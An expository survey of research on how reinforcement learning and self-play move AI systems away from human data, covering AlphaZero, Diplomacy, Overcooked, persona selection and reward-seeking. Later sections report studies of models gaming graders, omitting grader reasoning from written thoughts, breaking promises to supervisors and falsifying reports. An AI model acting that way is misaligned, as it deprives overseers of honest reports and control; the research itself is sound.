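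### The argument from less human data to less human minds

Silver and Sutton's warning that AI may become harder to interpret as it moves away from human data can rest on an argument with four premises:

1. As experience takes over more of a system's training, human data has less influence on the system.
2. Human data is what makes a system human-derived.
3. A system that is less human-derived resembles people less.
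4. People find it harder to understand, work with and predict a system that resembles them less.

The claim that different origins lead to less resemblance is the easiest to test, because researchers have studied several systems that learned without human examples.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess entirely from games against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, asked whether the program had nevertheless learned concepts that human players use.

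The researchers used probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a concept from the numbers inside a network. For example, to test for mobility, or how freely a player's pieces can move, an ordinary program first calculates the mobility score for many positions. The researchers then weight the network's internal numbers so that their weighted sum is as close as possible to that score. A penalty pushes most of the weights toward zero, which makes it harder for the probe to compute the concept itself. If the formula also works on new positions, the network's internal numbers contain the information in an accessible form.

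McGrath and colleagues took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program in which people had encoded their understanding of the game, and added 116 more. One simple concept is whether a player still has both bishops. They drew positions from 100,000 recorded games. They generally trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. They also tried to read the concepts directly from the board and from an untrained network.

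Many concepts that were hard to read from AlphaZero's network at the start became readable during training, most of them after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The preprint, by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), reports that from 64,000 steps onward, a probe in the middle of the network could explain more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. When the researchers predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from only the difference in the number of each piece, the weights approached the values that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen. AlphaZero began to use these values before it gave much weight to king safety or mobility, which is roughly the order in which human beginners learn these concepts.

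A probe can detect information that the network never uses, or something that is only correlated with the concept. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard or impossible to find. Stockfish's measure of threats became harder to detect as AlphaZero grew stronger, and most of the patterns in the network's later layers remain unexplained. So human concepts describe part of what AlphaZero learned, mostly in its earlier layers.

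AlphaZero and human players both discovered what a queen is worth, but their choice of first moves developed in opposite directions. Nearly all recorded human games between 1400 and 1800 began with the same move, and players gradually adopted others. The variety of first moves in the early games was equivalent to an even choice among about 1.3 moves, and by the end of the twentieth century this had risen to about 3.7 in top-level games. AlphaZero started with all 20 legal moves equally likely and narrowed them to the equivalent of about 7.

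### Concepts that people did not have

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack. They began with positions where two late versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected, looking for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that was stronger at every step of the chosen line. They treated each such pattern as a candidate concept.

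About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed the next two tests. The first checked whether a concept was teachable. The researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

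Four of the world's best grandmasters then tried puzzles based on 13 of these concepts. They first worked without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 (47%) afterward. Their results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

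In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreats the bishop. The grandmaster had put the bishop on its final square immediately, which looks more efficient. But the pawn's advance weakens the defenses around the opponent's king, which later lets AlphaZero sacrifice its queen for a knight and a bishop. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. Human players already knew that a bishop can provoke a weakness and that a queen is occasionally worth giving up, but AlphaZero's combination of these ideas was new.

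In the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) also describe a concept that one grandmaster didn't learn. It involved gaining space while behind in material and leaving the king less safe than usual. They suggest that human players follow rules such as bringing the king to safety early, whereas AlphaZero never learned to prioritize those rules.

The evidence that people can be taught these concepts is modest. Only four players took part, and no comparison group studied equally surprising solutions unrelated to the concepts, so the lesson may have just prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The filters also kept only concepts that another network could learn quickly, so the grandmasters' success is weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Still, the study weakens the premise that people can't easily understand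 thinking unlike their own, since good examples may make unfamiliar concepts familiar.

### Self-play in Diplomacy

Learning without human data looks very different in the game Diplomacy. Seven players compete to control a map of Europe, and all give their orders at the same time. One player's unit can support another's attack, but only if their orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to guess what a temporary ally will do.

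*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players, averaging a score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after an adjustment to reduce the effect of chance. In the full game, its results depended heavily on who the other players were.

For comparison, the researchers used SearchBot. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) explains how SearchBot starts from an imitation of human play and improves its moves by looking ahead. The researchers also trained an agent that began with networks trained on human games. It kept the human-trained network for suggesting moves and used self-play to improve its judgment of positions. The table shows how one agent scored against six copies of another. Players of equal strength would score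 14.3% each.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which run plays alone |
| Agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Agent started from human games | 0.5% |
| Agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Agent started from human games | 2.2% |

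SearchBot did far worse among six DORAs than DORA did among six SearchBots, so DORA wasn't simply a weak player. DORA also scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker agent based on human games. But two DORAs trained separately by the same method did badly against each other, apparently because each had learned its own way of coordinating. The opponents in the seven-player tests were programs, so these results are only indirect evidence of how DORA would do among people.

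### Cooking with human partners

Overcooked allows a more direct test with people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses a simplified version in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it. Both cooks receive the same reward, so neither gains from the other's mistakes.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They trained a model on half of this data to imitate human players, then used RL to train an agent that cooked with this model. Other agents trained only with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents. The researchers trained a second imitator on the remaining human data and used it in place of a person in the first tests. The self-trained agents did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the second imitator, and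 the agent that had practiced with a human model did far better with it than they did.

Sixty people then each played with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both kinds of self-trained agent in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Overall, its advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people learned, as the imitator couldn't, to work around the self-trained agents' habits.

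Those habits were sometimes very rigid. In a ring-shaped kitchen, a self-trained agent usually acted as if everyone would move in the same direction, either clockwise or counterclockwise, for one part of the job. When a person came the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until the person gave way. In another kitchen, it used only one of the two pots and waited for soup from that pot while its human partner filled the other.

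### Structure and convention

The structure of chess explains why AlphaZero found the value of a queen. A player who regularly trades a queen for a pawn will lose, wherever they learned the game. But two cooks moving around a ring-shaped kitchen only need to choose the same direction. Clockwise works as well as counterclockwise, so their choice is a convention.

Self-play can discover structure by itself, but it settles conventions arbitrarily. Suppose two people meet in a corridor, and each gets 1 point if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. An agent that trains with a copy of itself will learn one of these habits and always score 1 with that copy. If it is equally likely to learn either, it has a 50% chance of matching the people it later meets. If a job involves ten such choices, the chance of matching all of them is (1/2)¹⁰, about one in a thousand.

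AlphaZero makes arbitrary choices too. In a well-known chess opening, Black has two replies that many players today consider equally good. When McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times, two of the runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two favored the alternative just as strongly. This doesn't harm AlphaZero, because its opponent doesn't have to make the same choice. But in Diplomacy, two DORAs with different habits can fail to support each other's attacks.

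Wrong expectations about other players also do less harm in competition than in cooperation. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect play guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent. In a competitive example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent expects to earn 3 points against a competent rival and gets 7 when the rival makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, the agent expects to earn 8 points with its partner's help and gets only 1 when the partner does something else. Real agents don't play perfectly, however, so they don't have the guarantee that perfect play gives in competitive games. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent specifically to beat DORA, and it won 90.5% of its two-player games.

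One remedy is to train the agent with many different conventions so that it learns to adapt. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that in the ring-shaped kitchen, an agent trained this way was the only one to score higher with people than an expert human partner did. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), agents trained with varied partners and kitchens outscored earlier methods when playing with programs that imitate people. Varied training can therefore partly replace the human data that Carroll and colleagues' agent used. But while an agent can discover within seconds which way its partner is walking, it would need human data or long contact with people to learn a large body of conventions, such as a language or a legal system.

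Another remedy is to keep self-play close to human play, as with the Diplomacy agent that started from human games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes penalizing an agent's search for moving too far from the predicted human move. The resulting agent can be much stronger than an imitator and predict human moves at least as well.

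People's preferences can be as hard to guess as their conventions. In one version of Overcooked, tomato soup takes many more moves to make than onion soup and earns no extra reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows how an agent trained only on the reward ruins the plan of a partner who dislikes onions and is collecting tomatoes. The agent had learned how the kitchen works, but nothing in its training indicated that a partner might choose tomatoes.

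### Whether capable models converge

If the structure of chess leads AlphaZero to human concepts, the structure of the world might do the same for other systems. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations become more alike because they are all approximating the same reality. Fewer solutions work for a network that must do many tasks, and large networks tend to find the simpler ones.

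To test this, Huh and colleagues gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, did the same for the captions in a language model, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was greater for better language models, but the highest was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they leave open whether that counts as strong agreement.

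Later tests partly support the hypothesis. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the internal representations of different text models without matched examples, which would be very difficult if the models organized text in unrelated ways. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some measures of similarity rise simply because networks get larger. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent similarity in overall structure disappeared, but the models still represented the same items as close neighbors.

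These studies can't separate the influence of reality from the influence of people very well. People chose what to photograph and how to describe it, and the text models all learned from human writing, so the models may agree partly because they share human sources. AlphaZero is better evidence that a system can reach human concepts independently, but only for one small world with exact rules. Even if the hypothesis is true, it gives no reason to expect agreement about which side of a corridor to use.

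### Two imaginary learners

The other premises of the argument are easier to examine with imaginary systems. One such system is a learner that starts with random weights in a simulated human city. Its developers never train it to imitate text or demonstrations. It learns to open doors, buy food and cross the road, and earns rewards for completing jobs.

If the city's residents speak English, the learner has good reason to learn English, along with concepts such as rent, politeness and lunch. It would learn these through experience, but the residents' speech would come from people or from language models that had learned from people. The learner could therefore be far more human-derived than AlphaZero, even though neither imitated human data. Silver and Sutton's dog, raised among people, is a similar case.

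If an AI system learned in a town where all the other residents were beginners too, they would have to invent a language and choose which side of the road to drive on. But the doors and shops would still reflect human bodies and needs. A system can therefore be human-derived even without human data, because people also build the worlds in which systems learn.

In the earlier example, a language model was pretrained on 10¹³ tokens of human text, and RL used half of the total compute. If RL used 99% instead, it would cover about 10¹⁰ episodes. By Toby Ord's count, their pass/fail rewards would supply at most 10¹⁰ bits, compared with about 3 × 10¹³ from the text. Human data would account for 1% of the compute but more than 99.9% of the information counted. The model would also train on as much human text as it would without RL, so human data's share of compute can fall without the model getting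 less knowledge from people.

Even so few bits can change the model's goals and behavior. An instruction to maximize profit is much shorter than a textbook on bookkeeping. RL could therefore give the model a new goal while most of its knowledge remained human-derived. The model might still reason in fluent English about accounts, customers and the law while pursuing a goal that none of the writers it learned from would have wanted.

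| Part | AlphaZero | City learner with English-speaking residents | Text-trained model with 99% RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and concepts | Its own games | Experience of a human-designed city | Mostly human text |
| Language of reasoning | None | English or its own code | English at first, possibly changed by RL |
| Conduct and conventions | Its own games | Its residents | Human text, changed by reward |
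| Goals | Rules of chess | Reward chosen by developers | Human text and reward chosen by developers |
| World and tasks | Human-made game | Human-made city | Mostly human-made environments |

### Ghosts and animals

Andrej Karpathy wrote in his review of 2025 that AI developers are "summoning ghosts" and not growing animals. Evolution shaped human brains for survival, while training shapes language models to imitate text, solve puzzles and win users' approval. A ghost has human knowledge and a human way of speaking, but no body and no life to protect. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Karpathy allows that further training might make these ghosts more like animals, or less.

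Sutton prefers to start from what people share with other animals. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence. A squirrel learns by acting and observing what happens, without schooling or books. Silver and Sutton add that animals communicate through the same senses and muscles they use for everything else. Human language would be only one part of the surroundings of an agent that learned and communicated like an animal, but it makes up nearly all of a chatbot's.

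Karpathy's comparison to a ghost suits a model whose knowledge and language come from text. People who talk to such a model may take its familiar words as proof of familiar motives. Sutton's comparison to a squirrel suits a learner like the one in the city, at least before it learns to speak, and people may miss what that learner knows because it can't explain itself.

Neither comparison fits goals very well. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask whether an agent can judge its own success, and whether its standards of success are its own or come from outside. A living thing has to keep itself alive, so some events are good or bad for it whatever anyone else thinks. Rafiee and Sutton hold that language models can't evaluate their own outputs without an external signal. That claim is too strong for current models, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to check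 its work as it went. But the standard it applied still came from a reward that people had designed.

The same is true of most agents that learn from experience. Silver and Sutton list many signals that could serve as rewards, including profit, exam results, stock prices and "likes." Nearly all of these exist because people created markets, schools and social media. Somebody also has to decide that a supplies agent's reward should depend on pencils, whereas a squirrel doesn't need anyone to decide that food is good for it.

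A dog may be a better comparison than a ghost or a squirrel. Dogs learn from experience, as squirrels do, but breeders spent thousands of years choosing the ones that lived well with people. Developers also choose which agents to keep, and can reward an agent for being easy to work with as well as for getting the job done.

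## What reinforcement learning changes in models first trained on human text

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes some aspects of a model trained on human text much more than others. A model may keep nearly all its knowledge while its reasoning becomes harder to follow. It may also keep its friendly manner while learning to satisfy the automatic check used in training instead of the user.

### Why the base model persists

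Developers often add a penalty to RL for moving away from the base model. Let π₀(x) be the base model's probability of producing an output x, π(x) the trained model's probability, and r(x) the reward. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL(π‖π₀), the KL divergence, is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the trained model's outputs. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the trained model favors outputs that the base model rarely produces.

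The best possible result has a simple form, which *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives as

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Rearranging the formula gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. Putting this into the training objective turns it into β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every model, and the second is greatest when π equals π*.

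*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the base model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. An output that the base model would never produce keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

For example, the agent that orders school supplies might have to get pencils delivered by Friday. In 0.9% of attempts, the base model orders from the usual supplier, as a person would. This works 90% of the time, because the supplier sometimes runs out of stock. In 0.1% of attempts, the model splits the order among dozens of sellers in a way no person would think of, and this always works. Everything else it tries fails. After training, the ratio of the human-like method to the unfamiliar one is

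9 · exp(−0.1/β).

At β = 0.1, the human-like method is still about 3.3 times as common as the unfamiliar one. The two are equally common when β is about 0.046, and at β = 0.02 the unfamiliar method is about 16 times as common. Useless attempts almost disappear at both β = 0.1 and β = 0.02, so a developer who checked only whether the pencils arrived might not notice that the method had changed.

The outcome also depends on why the human-like method fails. If it fails because the model makes slips, such as typing the wrong address, RL can favor the attempts without slips. The human-like method then stays ahead by about 8 to 1, however weak the penalty is. In this example, RL moves the model away from the human-like method only when even a careful version of it does worse than the alternative.

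Many developers now leave out the penalty. As β approaches zero in the formula, reward determines which method the model uses and the base model only breaks ties, so with enough training the unfamiliar method should completely replace the human-like one. If each round of training made the model match its own successful attempts, the human-like method's lead would shrink by a factor of 0.9 per round and disappear after about 21 rounds, so stopping earlier would leave that method ahead. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its base.

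Rare methods also start at a disadvantage. At first, the human-like method would appear in about 13% of groups of sixteen attempts, and the unfamiliar one in 1.6%. The human-like method would therefore usually earn rewards first and become even more common. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* lists such "rich-get-richer" dynamics among the ways a model's state before RL shapes the result.

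Even without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RL tends to find a solution close to it when several work equally well. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proved this in *RL's Razor* for pass/fail rewards under simplifying assumptions. Of all the policies the model can represent that always succeed, RL converges to the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. For example, if the starting model used two ways of ordering pencils in a ratio of 9 to 1, and both always worked, the trained model would keep that ratio.

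### How much the weights change

RL also appears to leave most of a model's weights unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models from before and after RL and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were the same to within 0.00001. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had an unusually long RL run, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged. Imitation training left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

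The changed weights lay in nearly every layer. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs and let only those weights change, they got almost the same models. One of these scored 72.2% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8% for the model trained in full. Runs with different random seeds also changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance. The KL penalty had little effect on how many weights changed.

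Shenfeld and colleagues found a simpler explanation for these results than RL editing a small, special part of the network. In their models, RL made tiny changes throughout the network, but rounding hid most of them. Developers often store weights in a format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighboring values in this format are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.01 has no effect. When the researchers trained in a more precise format, performance was identical, but the weights that had seemed unchanged now changed. Their models were far smaller than R1-Zero, so rounding may not fully explain why 86.0% of R1-Zero's weights stayed the same. *The Path Not Taken* also lists numerical precision as one of three causes, along with RL's tendency to stay near the starting model and the geometry of that model's weights.

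The weight changes that improve reasoning seem to be simple. Researchers can split the change to a table of weights into components and rank them by size. Yuchen, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that the largest component alone recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning, in tests of 13 models and 10 algorithms. This agrees with the experiment in which Morris and colleagues trained only 13 numbers, and with Ord's argument that RL supplies little information.

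A small change in the weights can have a large effect on behavior, so counting changed weights is a poor way to measure what a model has kept. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this directly by testing models on skills unrelated to the new task, comparing RL without a penalty to imitation training. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then tested it on skills such as programming. They also trained a robot model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can and tested whether it could still do things like open drawers.

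As the models improved at the new task, RL left their old skills almost intact, while imitation damaged them, most severely after training on mathematics. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the *new* task had moved from the base model's, measured by KL divergence. This shift accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-recognition experiment it accounted for 96%, while measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%.

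Training on its own attempts seems to protect a model's old skills. Models trained to imitate their own correct answers stayed as close to the base model as those trained with GRPO. In the image experiment, models trained by imitation forgot even less than those trained with RL when the researchers chose labels as close as possible to the base model's own. Human knowledge can therefore survive RL because the model mostly practices things it already tended to write. However, each of these models trained on a single task, and Shenfeld and colleagues don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models. In a long run over thousands of tasks, there would be many more chances for a model to move away from its base.

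### The language of reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero began mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning, although nothing in its reward asked for this. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how RL can spread a trait that it doesn't target. It uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = Cov(w, s) / w̄,

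where *s* is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, *w* is how much training favors that attempt, and w̄ is the average of *w*. A trait spreads if it tends to occur in rewarded attempts, whether or not it helped to earn the reward. In an artificial test with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, traits that correlated with reward became more common under GRPO, and traits with a negative correlation became rarer.

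Reinforcement learning can make a habit more common even if the habit is only slightly correlated with success. If 10% of a model's attempts mix languages, and these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time, training on the successes raises the share of mixed attempts to 12% after one round and 41% after ten. Mixing might help, perhaps because one language has a shorter expression for some step, or it might just be more common on problems that the model finds easy.

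For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the language of the reasoning more consistent but slightly lowered performance, which gives a competitive developer some reason to tolerate reasoning that is hard to read. However, R1-Zero's mixing of two human languages is weak evidence for Silver and Sutton's prediction that agents will find something better than human language to think in, because the model still reasoned in human language.

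In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that used RL to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The reasoning they published from a late checkpoint is in ordinary English and easy to follow. They chose these passages as striking examples, so they don't show how readable the model's reasoning usually was.

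Readable reasoning can also be incomplete. On tests of whether the model acted to please its grader, the process that scores its work, two checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, then, the model acted to please the grader without mentioning it.

Højmark and colleagues also cite similar findings from Anthropic. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. These findings suggest that written reasoning can remain in readable English while leaving out more of what affects the model's actions, though they don't measure how much of a model's reasoning a person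 could follow in general.

Whether a model keeps reasoning in English may depend on what role the reasoning plays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest that if a model treats its written reasoning as the thoughts of a human-like character, the reasoning should stay readable. If the model treats it only as a step in a computation, it has no such reason to write as a person would. They don't know which description is correct.

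### The character of the assistant

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic use "persona" to mean a character that a model can simulate. To predict novels, speeches and online arguments, a base model has to learn how many different people and fictional characters behave. In their account, post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

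This resembles the Bayesian account of the KL penalty, but it concerns characters instead of single outputs. A base model might give a 95% chance that the Assistant is a careful programmer and a 5% chance that it is a malicious one. If a careful programmer would write a certain security flaw 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time, training on that flaw raises the probability of malice from 5% to about 72%. If the user asked for flawed code, perhaps for a lesson, both programmers would write it equally often, so the probability would stay at 5%.

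Researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. When the researchers changed the training prompts to ask for insecure code, the models did not become broadly malicious. In GPT-4o, an internal feature that strongly controls this kind of misbehavior also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The training seems to have strengthened a type of character that the model had already learned.

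Models show some human traits that developers had no obvious reason to reward in post-training. AI assistants write about "our ancestors," and a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Imitation of human text explains these traits better than RL does.

The most direct evidence is a 2026 experiment by Tice and others, cited by Marks and colleagues, that increased the share of pretraining text describing AI systems behaving badly or well. The finished assistants behaved worse or better accordingly. The effect persisted after post-training, which shows that what people write about AI can influence how later AI systems behave.

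RL can still change which character a model presents. In a toy project, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) used GRPO to train a Qwen model with 2 billion weights, using as the reward a score from 0 to 9 that the model gave each of its own answers. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the prompts in the same order. The resulting personas included one that claimed human-like feelings, a lover of the universe and a Party loyalist, while one run produced strings of hyphenated words. The original model had always denied having feelings, but many of the trained versions claimed to have them.

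All these runs started from the same pretrained knowledge, so a shared human origin doesn't ensure a particular character. But most of the personas are recognizable from human writing, which fits the idea that pretraining supplies the available characters. The reward in this experiment was almost arbitrary, so a developer who rewards consistent behavior should get less varied results.

RL on good conduct can also have broad effects. OpenAI researchers mixed a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness into an ordinary RL run, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. The model improved on 44 of 53 separate tests, and training on health conversations alone improved results outside health. Either a change of character or a set of useful general habits, such as checking whether a claim is true, would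 explain this, and the test scores don't distinguish between the two.

Behavior outside conversations is somewhat hard to explain with the persona selection model. In one test, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a user flips a coin. Heads would give the assistant a harmless probability problem, and tails would give it a request to help poison a city's water. The model completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model typically gave each result about a 50% chance. Post-training had therefore changed more than the Assistant's own lines, since the Assistant's preferences also affected the user's text.

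The theory is also hard to disprove. When an assistant makes a mistake that no person would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, the theory's proponents can say that the model is playing a human-like character badly. They expect much longer RL to give models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no persona, as AlphaZero developed its skill with no human character to draw on. It seems to them that the large increase in post-training during 2025 did not make the theory less useful for predicting what assistants do.

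### Whether RL teaches models to seek reward

Motives are harder to observe than character, since different motives can produce the same behavior. A coding agent may fix an order form because the user wants it to work or because the grader rewards passing tests. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* predicts a model's motives from how well they lead to behavior that training rewards and how likely the model was to have them before that training, so the base model again acts as the prior.

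Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To test this, they changed those beliefs by training two copies of a model to predict thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, graders preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then uses the style that graders supposedly prefer more than the other copy does, the model is giving graders' preferences more weight than users'.

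The documents have to describe graders' and users' preferences as conflicting, because a model that reads only that graders like a certain style might conclude that users like it too, and adopt it to help them. The researchers also tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please company leaders. The method mostly identified whom each model had learned to please, but for the model trained to please users, it slightly favored the grader on three of four tests.

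They then applied the method to four o3 checkpoints from different stages of RL, using harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints chose the grader's option more often when it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. Results changed much less when the conflict was between two of those three, so later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to whatever they read. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the others.

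The effect was larger in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often two checkpoints broke the promise, depending on what the documents had taught them about the grader.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

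In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leaders as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewards. At the early checkpoint, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task about doubled the odds that the model broke its promise. At the late checkpoint, the same belief multiplied the odds by nearly 70. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise at a rate close to the 87% in the table, as one would expect if it already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

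These checkpoints had no safety training, so their rates of promise-breaking don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The effect also may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) tried to repeat the study with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 probably had much less RL than o3, which might explain the difference, but so might the choice of training tasks.

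More varied training tasks may also make reward-seeking more likely, according to *Physics of RL*. In its toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very unlikely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common, which could help researchers test such arguments.

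One reason to expect this is that training reinforces a habit specific to one environment only there, but can reinforce reward-seeking, the strategy of finding out what the grader rewards, in every environment. As a simplified example, suppose a strategy's odds rise by 1% in each round of training in which it earns a reward. With 2,000 rounds in one environment, a local habit and reward-seeking grow equally, so if reward-seeking starts out a thousand times less likely, it stays that way. If the same 2,000 rounds are divided equally among ten environments, each local habit gets 200 rounds, but reward-seeking still gets 2,000. The extra 1,800 rounds multiply its odds relative to any local habit by about 60 million, so it easily overtakes them all.

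But a strategy of doing what the user wants also works in every environment, as long as the checks are accurate. Reward-seeking therefore gains an advantage from errors in the checks, not from variety alone, because only a reward-seeker adapts to what a faulty check accepts. Human text might make serving the user 99 times as likely as reward-seeking at the start. If serving the user then succeeds 98% as often, and each round trains the model to match the mix of strategies in its successful attempts, the two become equally likely after about 230 rounds. With perfect checks, the initial lead would never shrink. Snowflake's study of public software tasks showed that developers can't count on perfect checks.

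Reward-seeking would change a model's goals more than its knowledge. The model can already use what it learned from human text about teachers, examiners and employers to guess what a grader wants.

### What happens over several generations

A model in a new pretraining run starts with random weights and learns from human text again, so its weights don't carry over the effects of earlier RL. DeepSeek similarly discarded the weights from earlier RL when it made R1, but went back to the base model instead of repeating pretraining. It trained the base model on about 800,000 examples, including roughly 600,000 solutions written by an intermediate model. It removed solutions that were hard to read because they mixed languages, so the final model could learn from earlier RL without learning to mix them.

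Later models pick up some of those effects from text that earlier models wrote. Some of this text gets into pretraining data by accident. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages it used to train its base model included many answers from OpenAI's models. Developers also add such text on purpose. Microsoft reported that synthetic data made up 40% of the training mixture for Phi-4, a small model from 2024, and that rewritten web pages made up another 15%. The leading laboratories have generally not published such figures for their largest models.

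A simple calculation shows why the share matters. Let RL move some trait, such as a preference for terse reasoning, by an amount *d* in each generation. Let the next base model inherit a fraction *m* of its predecessor's total shift, where *m* is the share of its text that the predecessor wrote. Over many generations, the shift approaches

d + md + m²d + … = d / (1 − m).

If *m* is 40%, the total shift never exceeds about 1.7 times that of a single generation. If *m* is 90%, it can reach 10 times that of a single generation. It would grow without limit only if models learned entirely from their predecessors. Regular training on human text thus limits how far a trait can drift, even if every round of RL pushes it in the same direction.

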